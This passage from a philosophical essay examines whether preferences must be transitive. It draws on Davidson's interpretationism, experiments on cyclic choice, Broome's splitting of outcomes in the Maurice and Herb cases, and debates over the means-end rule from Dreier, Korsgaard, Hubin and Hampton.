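Davidson concludes that we cannot assign attitudes to people one at a time. What a belief or desire is about depends on its place among the person's other attitudes, so an interpreter has to look for a pattern that makes sense by the interpreter's own standards. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, and Davidson treats it as a requirement rather than a kindness. He writes that "too much confusion leaves nothing to be confused about." If we find no coherent pattern in someone's behaviour, we have no grounds for attributing any preferences to her, even foolish ones.

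This argument allows for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* describes charity as ruling out only predominant irrationality, and Davidson says we need to find a good deal of consistency in people before we can meaningfully accuse them of irrationality. Yolanda could have a cycle of preferences among three fruits if the rest of her preferences made sense. We could then criticize her for the cycle, which the strict constitutive view does not allow. But the argument gives her no reason to fix it, because she is already coherent enough for us to interpret her.

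### Transitivity and length

Davidson comes closer to the strict view when he discusses a single cycle. He compares preference to length, where transitivity looks undeniable. Suppose we test length by laying two rods side by side and seeing which sticks out. If we trust both this test and the transitivity of "longer than", we are committed to predicting that we will never find three rods where the first sticks out past the second, the second past the third, and the third past the first.

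Suppose three rods do. Davidson considers several possible reactions, and there is a similar reaction to three choices that form a cycle:

| Three rods form a cycle | Three choices form a cycle |
|---|---|
| "Longer than" is not transitive | Preference is not transitive |
| The test does not measure length | The choices do not reveal preferences |
| The rods are not rigid | The person changed her mind |

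If we gave up transitivity, we could not assign numbers to the rods, so we would have no use for the concept of length. If we gave up the test, it would be unclear what we had meant by calling one rod longer than another. Davidson thinks we don't have to blame one principle. The whole set of principles for measuring length helps to define what a rigid physical object is, just as conditions of coherence help to define what counts as a belief, a desire or an action.

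Davidson admits that the case of preference is less extreme, but he doubts that anyone can clearly say what should convince us that a person prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, all at the same time. He claims that we have no clear idea what would show decision theory to be false, and that we would accept a strained interpretation of almost any set of choices before we gave the theory up. He declines, however, to call it true by definition.

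The comparison with length is persuasive only if we need to represent preferences with numbers, as we do lengths. Without transitivity, we couldn't give every option a number that increased with preference. But many comparisons don't require such numbers. One football team may usually beat a second, which usually beats a third, which usually beats the first, and those results are still real. Baumann's Fred seems to compare his lunches in this way.

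Rabinowicz suggests a reply, although he is discussing indifference. When people compare options along several dimensions, separate comparisons are likely to produce intransitive results. So perhaps we should infer someone's ranking from all the evidence together and accept only transitive rankings. Fred's choices would then be evidence about his ranking, and one of them would be misleading. This is reasonable if he makes that choice carelessly or inconsistently, but hard to accept if he makes all three choices every week and can explain each of them.

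### Whether there is anything behind the pattern

Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour. Davidson thinks beliefs and desires are more than a convenient way of describing behaviour, though interpretationism can sound as if it denies this. He compares a desire to the solubility of a sugar cube. Calling the cube soluble means that it would dissolve in certain liquids and that something about the cube would cause it to. He thinks a person's reasons explain what she does only if they cause it in the right way.

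He illustrates this with a man who wants to break a pot and believes he can do it by stamping on the floor. The stamping doesn't affect the pot directly, but the noise makes a bystander swear. The man is so offended that he swings round and accidentally knocks the pot over. His belief and desire caused him to break the pot, but he did not break it for that reason. An interpreter who only compared what he wanted with what happened would wrongly conclude that he did.

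David Lewis and Daniel Dennett defended versions of interpretationism that differ over what having beliefs and desires requires beyond a pattern of behavior. Lewis asked how the physical facts about a person could determine what she believes, desires and means. Like Davidson, he thought that the right interpretation is the one that best fits general principles about people, including the principle that they are largely rational. But he took beliefs and desires to be inner states, identified by their typical causes and effects. So a state that usually plays the role of a certain desire in human beings could be that desire in an unusual person, even if it lacked its usual effects in her.

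Dennett placed more weight on prediction. He called predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent "the intentional stance", and held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires. He regarded the patterns this stance picks out as real, because someone who ignored them would miss something about the world. But he did not think each belief or desire had to correspond to a separate brain state. When people behave irrationally, he thought, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, and we have to explain the lapse by how they are built.

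Lewis and Dennett would therefore look for different things in Yolanda. If Lewis is right, she has her three preferences if she has the inner states that typically lead people to choose cherries over blueberries, and so on for the other two pairs. Her odd pattern of choices need not settle the matter. Dennett would use the description that best predicts her choices, which he assumes will be a description of someone broadly rational. But if she goes on choosing in the same circle for years, "she prefers each of these fruits to the next" will predict her choices better than any ranking combined with occasional slips. It is hard to see why someone who cares about prediction should reject that description because it contains a cycle.

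### Choices that keep going in a circle

In an experiment Amos Tversky published in 1969, some people did keep choosing in a circle. They chose between gambles from a series in which the chance of winning fell slightly at each step while the prize grew slightly. When two gambles were close together in the series, these people tended to ignore the small difference in the odds and choose the larger prize. When the gambles were far apart, they tended to choose the better odds. Tversky had them make the same choices many times, so it is hard to dismiss the cycles as slips. But he had selected these participants because they had already shown some tendency to choose this way.

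Michel Regenwetter and his colleagues later reanalysed such evidence and argued that most of it is compatible with transitive preferences. The difficulty lies in inferring a preference from how often someone makes a choice, as Davidson also did when he pooled his subjects' choices. Suppose someone's ranking varies from day to day. On a third of days she ranks A above B above C, on a third B above C above A, and on a third C above A above B. She will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Her most frequent choices form a cycle even though she never has a cyclic ranking.

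This explanation has a limit. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. So if a person always chooses according to some ranking, and the pair on offer does not affect which one, the frequencies of the three choices cannot add up to more than 2. In the example they add up to exactly 2. If someone chose A over B, B over C, and C over A 90% of the time each, the frequencies would add up to 2.7, which no such mixture of rankings could produce.

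This suggests an answer to Davidson's question about what should convince us that someone has cyclic preferences. Choices well above the limit, repeated many times, would be good evidence. A strict constitutivist could still say that the person adopts a new ranking whenever she sees a new pair. But then her rankings would depend on the question exactly as a cycle of preferences predicts, and little would distinguish the two explanations. Choices below the limit don't prove that someone's preferences are transitive, because a person with cyclic preferences who often made mistakes could make the same choices.

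In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg cite another kind of evidence that people habitually violate transitivity, the preference reversals that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered in the early 1970s. In a typical case, someone chooses a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a bet with a poor chance of a large prize, but asks for more money to sell the second bet. Suppose she asks $4 for the first and $6 for the second. If she values each bet at exactly her asking price, she prefers the first bet to the second, is indifferent between the second and $6, prefers $6 to $4, and is indifferent between $4 and the first bet. But people may not value a bet at the price they ask for it, so the fault may again lie either in the preferences or in the method of measuring them.

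### How much coherence an interpreter needs

Stephen Stich objected to Dennett that we often understand irrational people perfectly well. In one of his examples, a child at a lemonade stand gives a customer the wrong change. We can suppose that the child subtracted incorrectly without doubting that he has beliefs about coins. Stich thought that we can interpret people in terms of beliefs and desires only if they are similar to us, and we are not ideally rational.

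Davidson traces the demand for coherence to our need to see others, "nearly enough, as like ourselves". But the people in his experiment chose inconsistently in the early sessions, and the experimenters presumably would have too. If the demand comes from that need, an interpreter has reason to expect as much coherence as people usually have, which is less than perfect transitivity.

Christopher Cherniak proposed a weaker condition, which he called minimal rationality. To have beliefs and desires, someone must draw some of the inferences that follow from them and remove some of the inconsistencies, but need not do it all. His main reason was that nobody has the time or memory to do it all. A truth table to check whether 100 logically independent sentences could all be true together would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, which is more than 10³⁰.

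Preferences are easier to check for consistency than beliefs. Among 100 options there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and checking them all would be tedious but possible. Limits on time and memory are therefore a better excuse for an inconsistency in a large body of beliefs than for Yolanda's cycle among three fruits. Still, Cherniak's condition implies only that someone who never noticed or repaired any inconsistency would have no preferences. It does not imply that Yolanda lacks hers, and it sets no exact number of cycles at which preferences disappear.

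How much coherence a preference requires also depends on who can have attitudes. Davidson argued that only creatures with language can have beliefs. Suppes objects that a monkey picks up a stick because it expects to reach a banana with it, and that a crawling baby has beliefs about where it can safely go long before it can talk. He also denies that experiments on decision theory require us to interpret speech. If he is right, an interpreter can attribute a preference from quite a small pattern. The monkey's behaviour makes sense if it wants the banana and expects the stick to reach it, whatever its preferences among other foods.

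### Fitting a utility function to someone

Decision theory might seem to supply the pattern to look for. If someone's preferences satisfy the right axioms, theorems like Ramsey's provide a utility function and probabilities that fit them. An interpretationist could say that these are simply her desires and degrees of belief.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems do not support this. The theorems establish that we can describe a person as maximising expected utility, but not that the description fits what is going on in her mind, just as describing a cash machine as a tireless bank teller doesn't make it one. Suppose that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and we replace his beliefs and desires with Moriarty's but leave his preferences as they were. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although these no longer match his beliefs and desires.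 Easwaran (2014) agrees in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that such theorems don't guarantee that the probabilities they construct are the agent's degrees of belief.

An interpretationist may deny that this change in Holmes is possible. If preferences determine beliefs and desires, we cannot replace one and keep the other. Meacham and Weisberg answer that beliefs and desires are connected to much more than preferences, including anger, fear, perception and memory. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. Inferring their beliefs only from their preferences would be arbitrary. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on preferences alone, but less so for Davidson, who also considers what people say, hope, fear and intend.

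Meacham and Weisberg also share Buchak's worry about norms that nobody can violate, since on this proposal everyone who has utilities already obeys decision theory. An interpretationist can avoid this by requiring only that decision theory fit people approximately. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories fit people better, such as cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose between gambles. An interpreter who wanted the closest fit would then have to attribute less coherent preferences to people.

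A follower of Davidson can answer that interpretation is meant to do more than fit the data. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. A theory could predict this behaviour very accurately without explaining why $10 was worth the drive in one case and not in the other. We look for coherence because we want to understand people's reasons. But people sometimes act without good reasons, and a coherent interpretation of their behaviour would then be inaccurate.

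### Making room for error

The strict and dispositional views explain apparent failures of coherence differently. In a 2009 paper, Stephen Finlay defended the strict view that nobody can intend an end, believe that some means is necessary for it, and fail to intend the means. If this is right, the so-called requirement to intend the necessary means is a description of everyone who has ends rather than an instruction to them.

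Worsnip thinks Finlay goes too far. He imagines that you intend to tell a friend that her partner is cheating on her, and you know the only way is to call her today. You might still not intend to call, because you never quite bring the two thoughts together. But it would be hard to understand you if you calmly announced that you fully intend to tell her, that you must call today to do so, and that you don't intend to call. In that case, he thinks, you only wish to tell her. Intentions differ from wishes partly because, if you saw the whole situation clearly, you would be disposed to revise an intention or adopt the means to it.

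Worsnip gives a similar account of preference, using the example of a philosopher planning his Saturday. When the philosopher compares working on an article with volunteering at a homeless shelter, he prefers the article. When he compares volunteering with watching television, he prefers volunteering, because choosing television would seem callous. But when he compares television with the article, he is tired and prefers television. He can have all three preferences as long as he never considers the options together. If he did, and felt no pressure to change any of his preferences, Worsnip would say he had only desires that counted in favour of each option, not preferences about what to do all things considered.

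Finlay's approach is harder to extend to preference. The philosopher's attitudes last long enough to affect his plans, which counts against saying that he has no preferences among his three options or that he changes his mind with each comparison. He rules out volunteering after comparing it with the article, then compares the article with television, and spends the day watching television. To explain this, we need to say that he preferred the article to volunteering and television to the article. He may still be disposed to choose volunteering over television if asked about that pair.

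Worsnip's approach fits this case better, but the experiment with Carlsmith does not directly support it. Davidson and Carlsmith designed the options so that subjects could not remember their earlier choices and therefore could not see that those choices formed cycles. The subjects became more consistent, but not through the clear awareness of a conflict that Worsnip describes. To look for the disposition he has in mind, an experimenter would have to show people their cycles and ask whether they wanted to change anything.

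Some people might not. Worsnip discusses the similar case of philosophers who claim to believe both a statement and its negation because they think some contradictions are true. He replies that any theory of belief will sometimes contradict what people say about their own minds, so their reports cannot settle what they believe. But he would have more trouble saying this about someone who agreed with Temkin and kept choosing in a circle, because her actions would support her report.

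Worsnip could instead use an idea he introduces to deal with weakness of will. People can knowingly fail to intend what they believe they ought to do, and he does not want to deny that they have that belief. He suggests that incoherence comes in degrees, and that the disposition to resolve it can be weak enough for something else to block it. Temkin's follower might then have cyclic preferences and a disposition to revise them that is blocked by her theory. But a blocked disposition is difficult to detect, and Worsnip would need some evidence of it, such as a lingering discomfort when she looks at her three preferences together.

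## A traveller choosing between home, Rome and the mountains

A follower of Temkin defends her cyclic preferences by rejecting transitivity. Maurice, a character in Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), can keep transitivity because he denies that his preferences form a cycle.

If Maurice has to choose between staying at home and visiting Rome, he stays at home, because cities bore him. Between Rome and mountaineering he chooses Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. But between home and mountaineering he chooses mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. He doesn't feel like a coward when he chooses Rome over the mountains, since he regards that as a cultured thing to do. With H for home, R for Rome and M for mountaineering, his preferences seem to be

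H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H.

Maurice can reply that "home" covers two different options:

- Hᵣ: staying at home, having turned down Rome
- Hₘ: staying at home, having turned down the mountains

He likes the first very much and dislikes the second, because only the second makes him a coward. His preferences are then

Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ,

which is an ordinary ranking from best to worst. Philosophers call this move reindividuating the outcomes, or more simply splitting an option.

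In many cases the move seems fair. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses the economist Amartya Sen's example of a host who offers you two desserts and keeps the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, you politely take the small one. Few people would call you incoherent, since taking the big apple is rude only when it leaves your host with the small one.

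### When every difference counts

The same move is less convincing in the case of Herb, an investor. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) describes him as wanting only a good return on his shares. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen. If "Fiat, having turned down Renault" and "Fiat, having turned down Volkswagen" are different options, Herb can rank the first highest and the second lowest, and his cycle disappears too.

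Anyone can do this with any cycle. Suppose we label every option with the alternative that the person turned down. Maurice's three choices become

Hᵣ ≻ Rₕ, Rₘ ≻ Mᵣ, Mₕ ≻ Hₘ.

Transitivity constrains choices only when the same option loses one comparison and wins another. Here each of the six options appears in only one comparison, so transitivity rules out none of the traveller's possible choices. The same is true with 100 options, which form 4,950 pairs. Labelling turns the 100 options into 9,900, each of which appears in a single pair, so whatever someone chooses from each pair is compatible with transitivity.

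So if any difference is enough to count one option as two, no pattern of choice can violate the axiom. Money pump arguments cannot solve this problem, because Maurice has paid to return to where he started only if the home he ends up with is the same option as the home he gave up.

### Broome's challenge to the Humean

David Hume wrote that someone could prefer the end of the world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason. Broome calls people extreme Humeans if they think no preferences are irrational, even in combination. A moderate Humean agrees that no preference is irrational on its own, but thinks some combinations are, including cycles. On this view, Peter may prefer mouse droppings to carrots, as long as that fits his other preferences. The moderate view is a natural one for a decision theorist.

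Broome argues that nobody can stay a moderate Humean. Unrestricted splitting of outcomes would leave transitivity without content, and he sees two ways to prevent this. One is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, which Broome calls a justifier. The other is to allow any amount of splitting but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that no justifier separates.

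Herb's preferences are incoherent under both rules if what he turned down is not a justifier. Under the first rule there is only one Fiat option, so his preferences form a cycle. Under the second there are two, but he must be indifferent between them. He prefers the first Fiat option to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to the second Fiat option, so transitivity requires him to prefer the first Fiat option to the second, which he can't do while being indifferent between them.

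But under each rule, Herb may not prefer one particular thing to another, whatever else he prefers, and a Humean cannot accept that. If she says that every preference is rational, then every difference is a justifier, and transitivity is empty again. Mamou quotes Broome's conclusion that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean."

Broome is not a Humean. He thinks a difference is a justifier when it affects how good an outcome is. If staying at home really would be cowardly, that makes it worse, and Maurice may rank the two home options differently.

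It is hard to say where such distinctions should stop. In a variation by Filipović, Maurice goes mountaineering because if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly watching it after turning down the real thing. Whether he may treat staying at home after turning down the mountains as a separate option depends on whether feeling silly makes the evening worse. Filipović thinks we can't settle that without first deciding whether it is rational for Maurice to make the distinction. If feeling silly counts, it is unclear why Herb's hatred doesn't.

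Under Broome's rule, transitivity still has some content as long as some differences clearly don't matter. But we can be no more certain about what transitivity forbids than about which differences are worth minding.

Broome also relies on "better than" being transitive, which he regards as a matter of logic. Temkin thinks we should seriously consider giving this up. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, restates Temkin's argument with a series of bad experiences that runs from a month of torture, through food poisoning and bee stings, to a mosquito bite that lasts many years. Each experience seems better than the next, which is slightly milder but lasts much longer, yet the mosquito bite seems better than the torture. Temkin can concede that transitivity is part of our traditional concept of "better" and invite us to adopt a new one.

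If Broome is right, someone who always preferred the better option could not have cyclic preferences. This explains what is wrong with such preferences, but the fault it identifies is a mistake about what is good. Coherence then looks more like a by-product of valuing things correctly than a demand in its own right.

### Preferences that no choice can show

Maurice's new ranking contains four options and therefore six preferences. He can reveal only half of them by choosing.

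| Preference | Can Maurice face this choice? |
|---|---|
| Hᵣ ≻ R | Yes |
| R ≻ M | Yes |
| M ≻ Hₘ | Yes |
| Hᵣ ≻ M | No; if he could go mountaineering, staying at home would be Hₘ |
| R ≻ Hₘ | No; if he turned down Rome, staying at home would be Hᵣ |
| Hᵣ ≻ Hₘ | No; nobody can offer him home against home |

He started with the first three preferences, and transitivity requires him to add the last three. So transitivity constrains only preferences he could never act on. Broome calls a preference practical if someone could show it in a choice, and he concludes that a Humean must allow any pattern of practical preferences.

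It is not even clear that Maurice has the last three preferences. In *Ethics out of Economics*, a collection that reprints the paper on Humeans, Broome (1999) uses a definition common among economists, on which a person prefers A to B if she would choose A over B, given the choice. But we cannot imagine anyone having a choice between Hᵣ and Hₘ. A Humean who accepts this definition will therefore find no further preferences to which transitivity could apply.

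A friend could try to get round this by letting Maurice choose which invitation she sends him. If he asks for Rome, he will decline the invitation and end up with Hᵣ. If he asks for the mountains, he will go. His request seems to show whether he prefers Hᵣ to M. But he may think it cowardly to ask for Rome just to avoid the mountains. In that case, staying at home after making this request is another option, and his preference between Hᵣ and M remains hidden.

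### Asking Maurice to imagine the choice

James Dreier defended decision theory in 1996 as a purely formal theory for assessing how preferences fit together, not what anyone should want. He accepts that transitivity applies to preferences that no choice can reveal, but thinks people can often identify them by imagining the options. Maurice can imagine staying at home with no cowardice involved (Hᵣ) and compare that with mountaineering. If he prefers Hᵣ, his preferences may well be transitive. If he still prefers mountaineering, they are not, because he prefers Hᵣ to Rome and Rome to mountaineering.

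Dreier can therefore distinguish two people who make the same choices. Maurice cares about what he turned down. Someone else might choose as he does without having thought about cowardice, and be unable to say why turning down the mountains makes a difference. For her there is only one home option, so her preferences form a cycle. Yolanda also fails the test if it makes no difference to her which fruit she turned down.

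Mamou objects that the test can give the wrong result. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing and Rome, and gets homesick in Rome only if she could have stayed at home. She would prefer skiing to Hᵣ, so she fails the test, although her preferences seem reasonable. Alanis is just like Mauricette, except that she happens to prefer Hᵣ to skiing. She therefore passes, although that preference has nothing to do with her cycle.

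These cases show that we have to split the right option, which for Mauricette is Rome. She ranks Rome without homesickness first, then skiing, then home, then Rome with homesickness. We should ask her whether she would choose Rome over home if she wouldn't be homesick, and she presumably would. Mamou anticipates a repair like this and objects that people would have to examine a great many impossible choices before they could claim to be rational. He is right that there would be many. If we label each of 100 options with the alternative the person turned down, we get 9,900 labelled options. A complete ranking of these covers about 49 million pairs, of which the person could actually face 4,950.

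Filipović points out that Herb can pass too. He only has to distinguish owning Fiat shares after turning down Renault from owning them after turning down Volkswagen, and say that he prefers the first to both the second and Volkswagen. Filipović's main complaint is that anyone with cyclic preferences could do the same, so the theory could not convincingly rule anything out. A Humean can reply that Herb is supposed to care only about returns, and Fiat shares earn the same whichever shares he turned down. If he knows this and still ranks the two Fiat options differently, his preferences don't fit his aim, a failing that moderate Humeans recognise. If he hates owning Fiat instead of Volkswagen for its own sake, he wants something besides money, which makes him peculiar but not incoherent.

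In another version, Herb expects Fiat shares to do worse than Volkswagen shares because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. That belief is foolish, and Hume himself allowed that a preference based on a false judgment can be unreasonable. So on Dreier's theory some preferences can still be unreasonable, but a person's choices alone can't show that she is incoherent, because she may always have hidden preferences that make those choices coherent.

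### Including everything the agent cares about

Mamou thinks Broome is asking decision theory to do a job that isn't its own. When a textbook lists only sums of money as the outcomes of bets on the colour of a ball from an urn, it assumes that the bettor doesn't care about the colour for its own sake. If she does, the description is wrong and we should change it before we apply any axioms. Maurice likewise has to decide whether "home" includes everything he cares about. If it does, he has a cycle, and if it doesn't, he has a ranking of four options. The moderate Humean then applies transitivity to whichever description is complete, and leaves the choice of description to a separate theory.

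A different formal framework would not remove the need for that choice. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the desirability of an option is an average over the ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities. If C is the proposition that Maurice looks like a coward, then

Des(H) = Des(H and not C) · P(not C | H) + Des(H and C) · P(C | H).

Suppose that staying at home is worth 10 to him if it isn't cowardly and 0 if it is, while Rome is worth 7 and mountaineering 4. If there is an even chance that staying at home will be cowardly, it is worth 5. But once he knows the alternative, home is worth 10 if the alternative is Rome and 0 if it is mountaineering. The formula reproduces all three of his choices, but only because we put C into the description, and Mamou accepts that we cannot use the formula to decide whether C belongs there.

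The drawback of Mamou's reply is that decision theory alone can no longer determine whether anyone is rational. He admits that someone could still argue against Humeans when discussing the separate theory. Filipović adds that a person's concerns now determine first which outcomes are different and then how she ranks them. If she ranks Fiat in two places, she evidently cares about whatever separates the two, so her concerns will always split Fiat into the two outcomes she needs.

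Filipović's point is strongest if we learn what people care about only from their choices, but we often have other evidence. If Maurice dreads looking like a coward, he should be relieved when a storm closes the mountains and he can stay at home with a clear conscience. If he is disappointed, he probably didn't choose mountaineering for fear of looking like a coward.

### Liking, choosing and judging

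Whether this evidence counts depends on what a preference is. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, distinguishes three things people could mean by the word. One is liking an option more, and another is choosing it. These can differ, since you might like coffee better with cream but choose it black because your doctor has told you to avoid cream. Some decision theorists mean a third thing, a judgment that one option is more desirable than another.

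Whether Maurice can have a hidden preference between Hᵣ and Hₘ depends on what preferring is. If it is choosing, he has none. If it is liking, he can have one, since one prospect can please him more than the other. If it is judging, he can easily judge that staying at home is better when it isn't cowardly, even though he can't be offered a choice between the two.

Wedgwood also warns against choosing a definition of preference because it makes preferences coherent. Suppose you prefer, by definition, whichever option you expect to bring you more money. Your preferences will be transitive, because amounts of money are. But it would no longer be plausible that rational people choose what they prefer, since they would have to refuse any insurance policy that cost more than its expected payout. He has a similar worry about interpretationist definitions, on which a good interpretation of a person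 has to make their preferences satisfy the axioms as far as possible. Such definitions may help economists to predict behaviour, but they guarantee only that people act as if they had those preferences.

He concludes that preferences, as Humeans understand them, need not be coherent even in a rational person. He thinks rational people choose what has the greatest expected goodness, not what best satisfies their preferences. This view gives up Humeanism, as Broome did, and it has a practical drawback. According to a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Bermúdez objects that a theory based on what is objectively better could assess people's choices but not guide them, because nobody can use the betterness relation itself to decide what to do.

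One could also say that a person prefers whichever option is more desirable given all their attitudes, even if they have never compared the two. Maurice could then prefer Hᵣ to Hₘ without having thought about it, because he would reach that verdict if he deliberated well. But anyone who says this would have to explain how his boredom, fear and pride combine into a single verdict. If the explanation gives each option a degree of desirability, his preferences are automatically transitive, and he can go wrong only by misjudging them or failing to act on them.

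### The price for each view

If interpreters may split options freely, the strict constitutive view excludes nobody, because any set of choices between pairs then fits some transitive ranking. Davidson split outcomes in the same way when he defended decision theory, counting winning nothing after turning down a sure $400 as a different outcome from simply winning nothing.

To say anything about Yolanda, a strict constitutivist has to limit what interpreters can do, perhaps by letting them attribute only concerns that are normal for people in her position. Whether she has preferences would then depend partly on whether it is normal to care which fruit you turned down. It would be odd if she could gain or lose her preferences because other people's concerns had changed.

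The dispositional view has a milder version of this problem. If we apply Worsnip's test to Maurice and write "home" on his sheet of paper, he may correct the description and keep every preference. Worsnip can accept this, but he then has to say which description captures Maurice's actual attitudes before we can tell whether they are incoherent.

People who treat transitivity as a norm and want it to restrict what people choose must also claim that cowardice is worth caring about and that the name of a rejected car company is not. This is awkward for anyone who holds that coherence binds agents whatever they want. Kolodny could reply that once we know which differences Herb has reason to care about, a further demand for coherence adds nothing. Dreier avoids this problem by applying the norm to all of a person's preferences, including those that no choice can reveal, but then her choices alone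 cannot show that she has violated it.

Filipović would rather stop splitting options and accept that transitivity is not a universal requirement. It could apply to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's travels. This fits most people's reaction to the two men. But accepting it means giving up the idea that transitivity binds agents simply because they are agents, and we still have to work out where the requirement applies.

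## Someone who wants an end and is unmoved by the means

If transitivity binds an investor but not a traveller, it is not a norm that binds every agent. The usual candidate for such a norm is the requirement to take the means to one's ends. Jollimore (2005) observes in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational* that philosophers often doubt whether we have any reason to act morally, but rarely doubt that we have reason to take effective steps towards our own goals.

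James Dreier tested this requirement in a 1997 paper, "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality", with a character called Ann. She has an end and knows how to achieve it, but she isn't moved to do so. Suppose, for example, that she wants her cold room to be warmer and knows that closing the window is the only thing that will warm it. She isn't tired or fond of fresh air, and nothing else she wants counts against getting up, but she still isn't moved to close the window.

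Under Dreier's means-end rule, anyone who desires something and believes that an act will bring it about ought to perform that act. So Ann ought to close the window. But Humeans trace people's reasons to their desires, so they seem to need to identify a desire that gives Ann a reason to follow the rule. Perhaps she has no desire to follow it.

Suppose we give Ann that desire. She knows that closing the window would now satisfy it and also warm the room. But closing the window is only a means to this second end, and Ann isn't moved by means to her ends. If we added a third desire, to take the means to satisfying the second, she still wouldn't close the window, for the same reason.

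Dreier calls this the Tortoise argument, after Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". Carroll's Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid but refuses to draw the conclusion. Achilles persuades him to accept, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows from the first two, but the Tortoise still doesn't draw it.

| | The Tortoise | Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other; two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing | She wants a warmer room; she believes that closing the window will warm it |
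| Missing step | Concluding that the two sides are equal | Being moved to close the window |
| First addition | "If those premises are true, the two sides are equal" | A desire to take the means to her ends |
| Second addition | "If all three premises are true, the two sides are equal" | A desire to take the means to satisfying that desire |

Dreier concluded that no desire could give the means-end rule its status. On a Humean view, someone who doesn't care about other people may have no reason to spare them pain, but she would have one if she came to care. No new desire could give Ann a reason to take the means to her ends, because a desire gives her a reason to do something only if she is already disposed to take those means. So Humeans have to accept at least one rule that applies to people whatever they want.

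The argument doesn't settle what kind of status the rule has. Jollimore notes that Ann need not acknowledge the rule, as long as she is moved to act as it requires. So she lacks a disposition, and the regress shows that no desire can replace it. But a person can need a disposition without being commanded to have it. For example, someone who cannot remember the beginning of a sentence by its end also lacks something that no further sentence could supply, and we would not say that she had disobeyed anyone.

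Brunero (2005) interprets the regress differently. He thinks that instrumental rationality involves a commitment to combine willing an end with taking the means, and that this commitment cannot also be one of the things we combine. If he is right, the regress shows where the commitment belongs in a person's psychology but does not support instrumentalism, the view that practical rationality is only instrumental rationality. Other requirements might involve commitments of the same kind.

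### Whether Ann wants a warmer room

One might reasonably doubt that Ann wants a warmer room. If wanting something is being moved to bring it about, she seems not to, and we were wrong to say that she does.

Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, holds that, roughly, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleased when you vividly imagine it. A plumber who is concentrating on a dripping tap still wants his children to be happy, because the thought would please him if he had it. On this account, Ann could still want a warm room if the thought of it delighted her, even if she did nothing to get one.

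Warren Quinn described the opposite case, a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. Quinn could not see how this disposition gave the man any reason to turn on radios. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, agrees, but denies that this counts against Humeans, because valuing something takes more than a disposition to do it. People are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings, for example, without valuing it.

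These examples suggest that people can, at least occasionally, want an end without being moved to take the means to it. It is harder to believe that someone could be like this with all of their ends. If Ann never did anything about any of her supposed ends, we would probably say she was only daydreaming about them. The means-end rule could then apply to every agent, even though an agent can break it only sometimes.

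### A rule that nobody could break

Christine Korsgaard's account requires that Ann's failure be possible, and in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) she argues that the Humean view rules it out. On her reading, Hume identifies a person's end with what she wants most, and judges what she wants most by what she does. If Ann leaves the window open, that must be what she wanted most, and she took the means to it. Since anything she did would have counted as following the instrumental principle, the principle could not have guided her.

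Hubin illustrates the worry with the king in *The Little Prince*, who insists that everyone obey him. When the prince cannot stop yawning, the king orders him to yawn sometimes and sometimes not. When the prince asks him to command a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to command one at the time the sun will set. Nobody disobeys him, but he has no authority over anything, because he commands only what he expects to happen anyway.

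The fault therefore lies in how the king arrives at his orders. Hubin doesn't think the impossibility of disobeying them would be enough to show a fault. He imagines a subject in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments who believes that pressing a button will give another person an electric shock. She refuses because she thinks it is wrong to harm innocent people. The button actually does nothing, so she could not have broken her rule by pressing it, but the rule still guided her.

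With that correction, Hubin accepts Korsgaard's objection to anyone who defines people's ends by their behaviour, but he denies that Humeans have to define ends this way. His character Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother and tries to get it by avoiding conflict. This will never work, because her mother will change only if Amelia stands up to her. So given her end, Amelia should do something she is neither doing nor trying to do, and that is enough for a principle to correct her.

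Korsgaard anticipated a reply of this kind. If Humeans distinguish what Amelia really wants from what she pursues, they have to say that she ought to do what she really wants. Korsgaard thinks this "ought" cannot come from the instrumental principle, which only requires people to take the means to ends they already have, so Humeans must have assumed a further requirement of reason. She goes further and holds that nobody can be required to take the means to their ends unless there are also norms governing which ends to adopt.

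Jean Hampton made a related argument in *The Authority of Reason* (1998). In "if you want the room warmer, you ought to close the window", the "ought" applies to Ann only because of her desire, but it isn't itself a desire, and Ann has the desire without being moved. Whatever authority the "ought" has over her must therefore come from something other than her desire. Many philosophers reject categorical imperatives because they find such authority mysterious. Hampton replied that hypothetical imperatives have the same authority, so these philosophers should either reject both or drop this objection.

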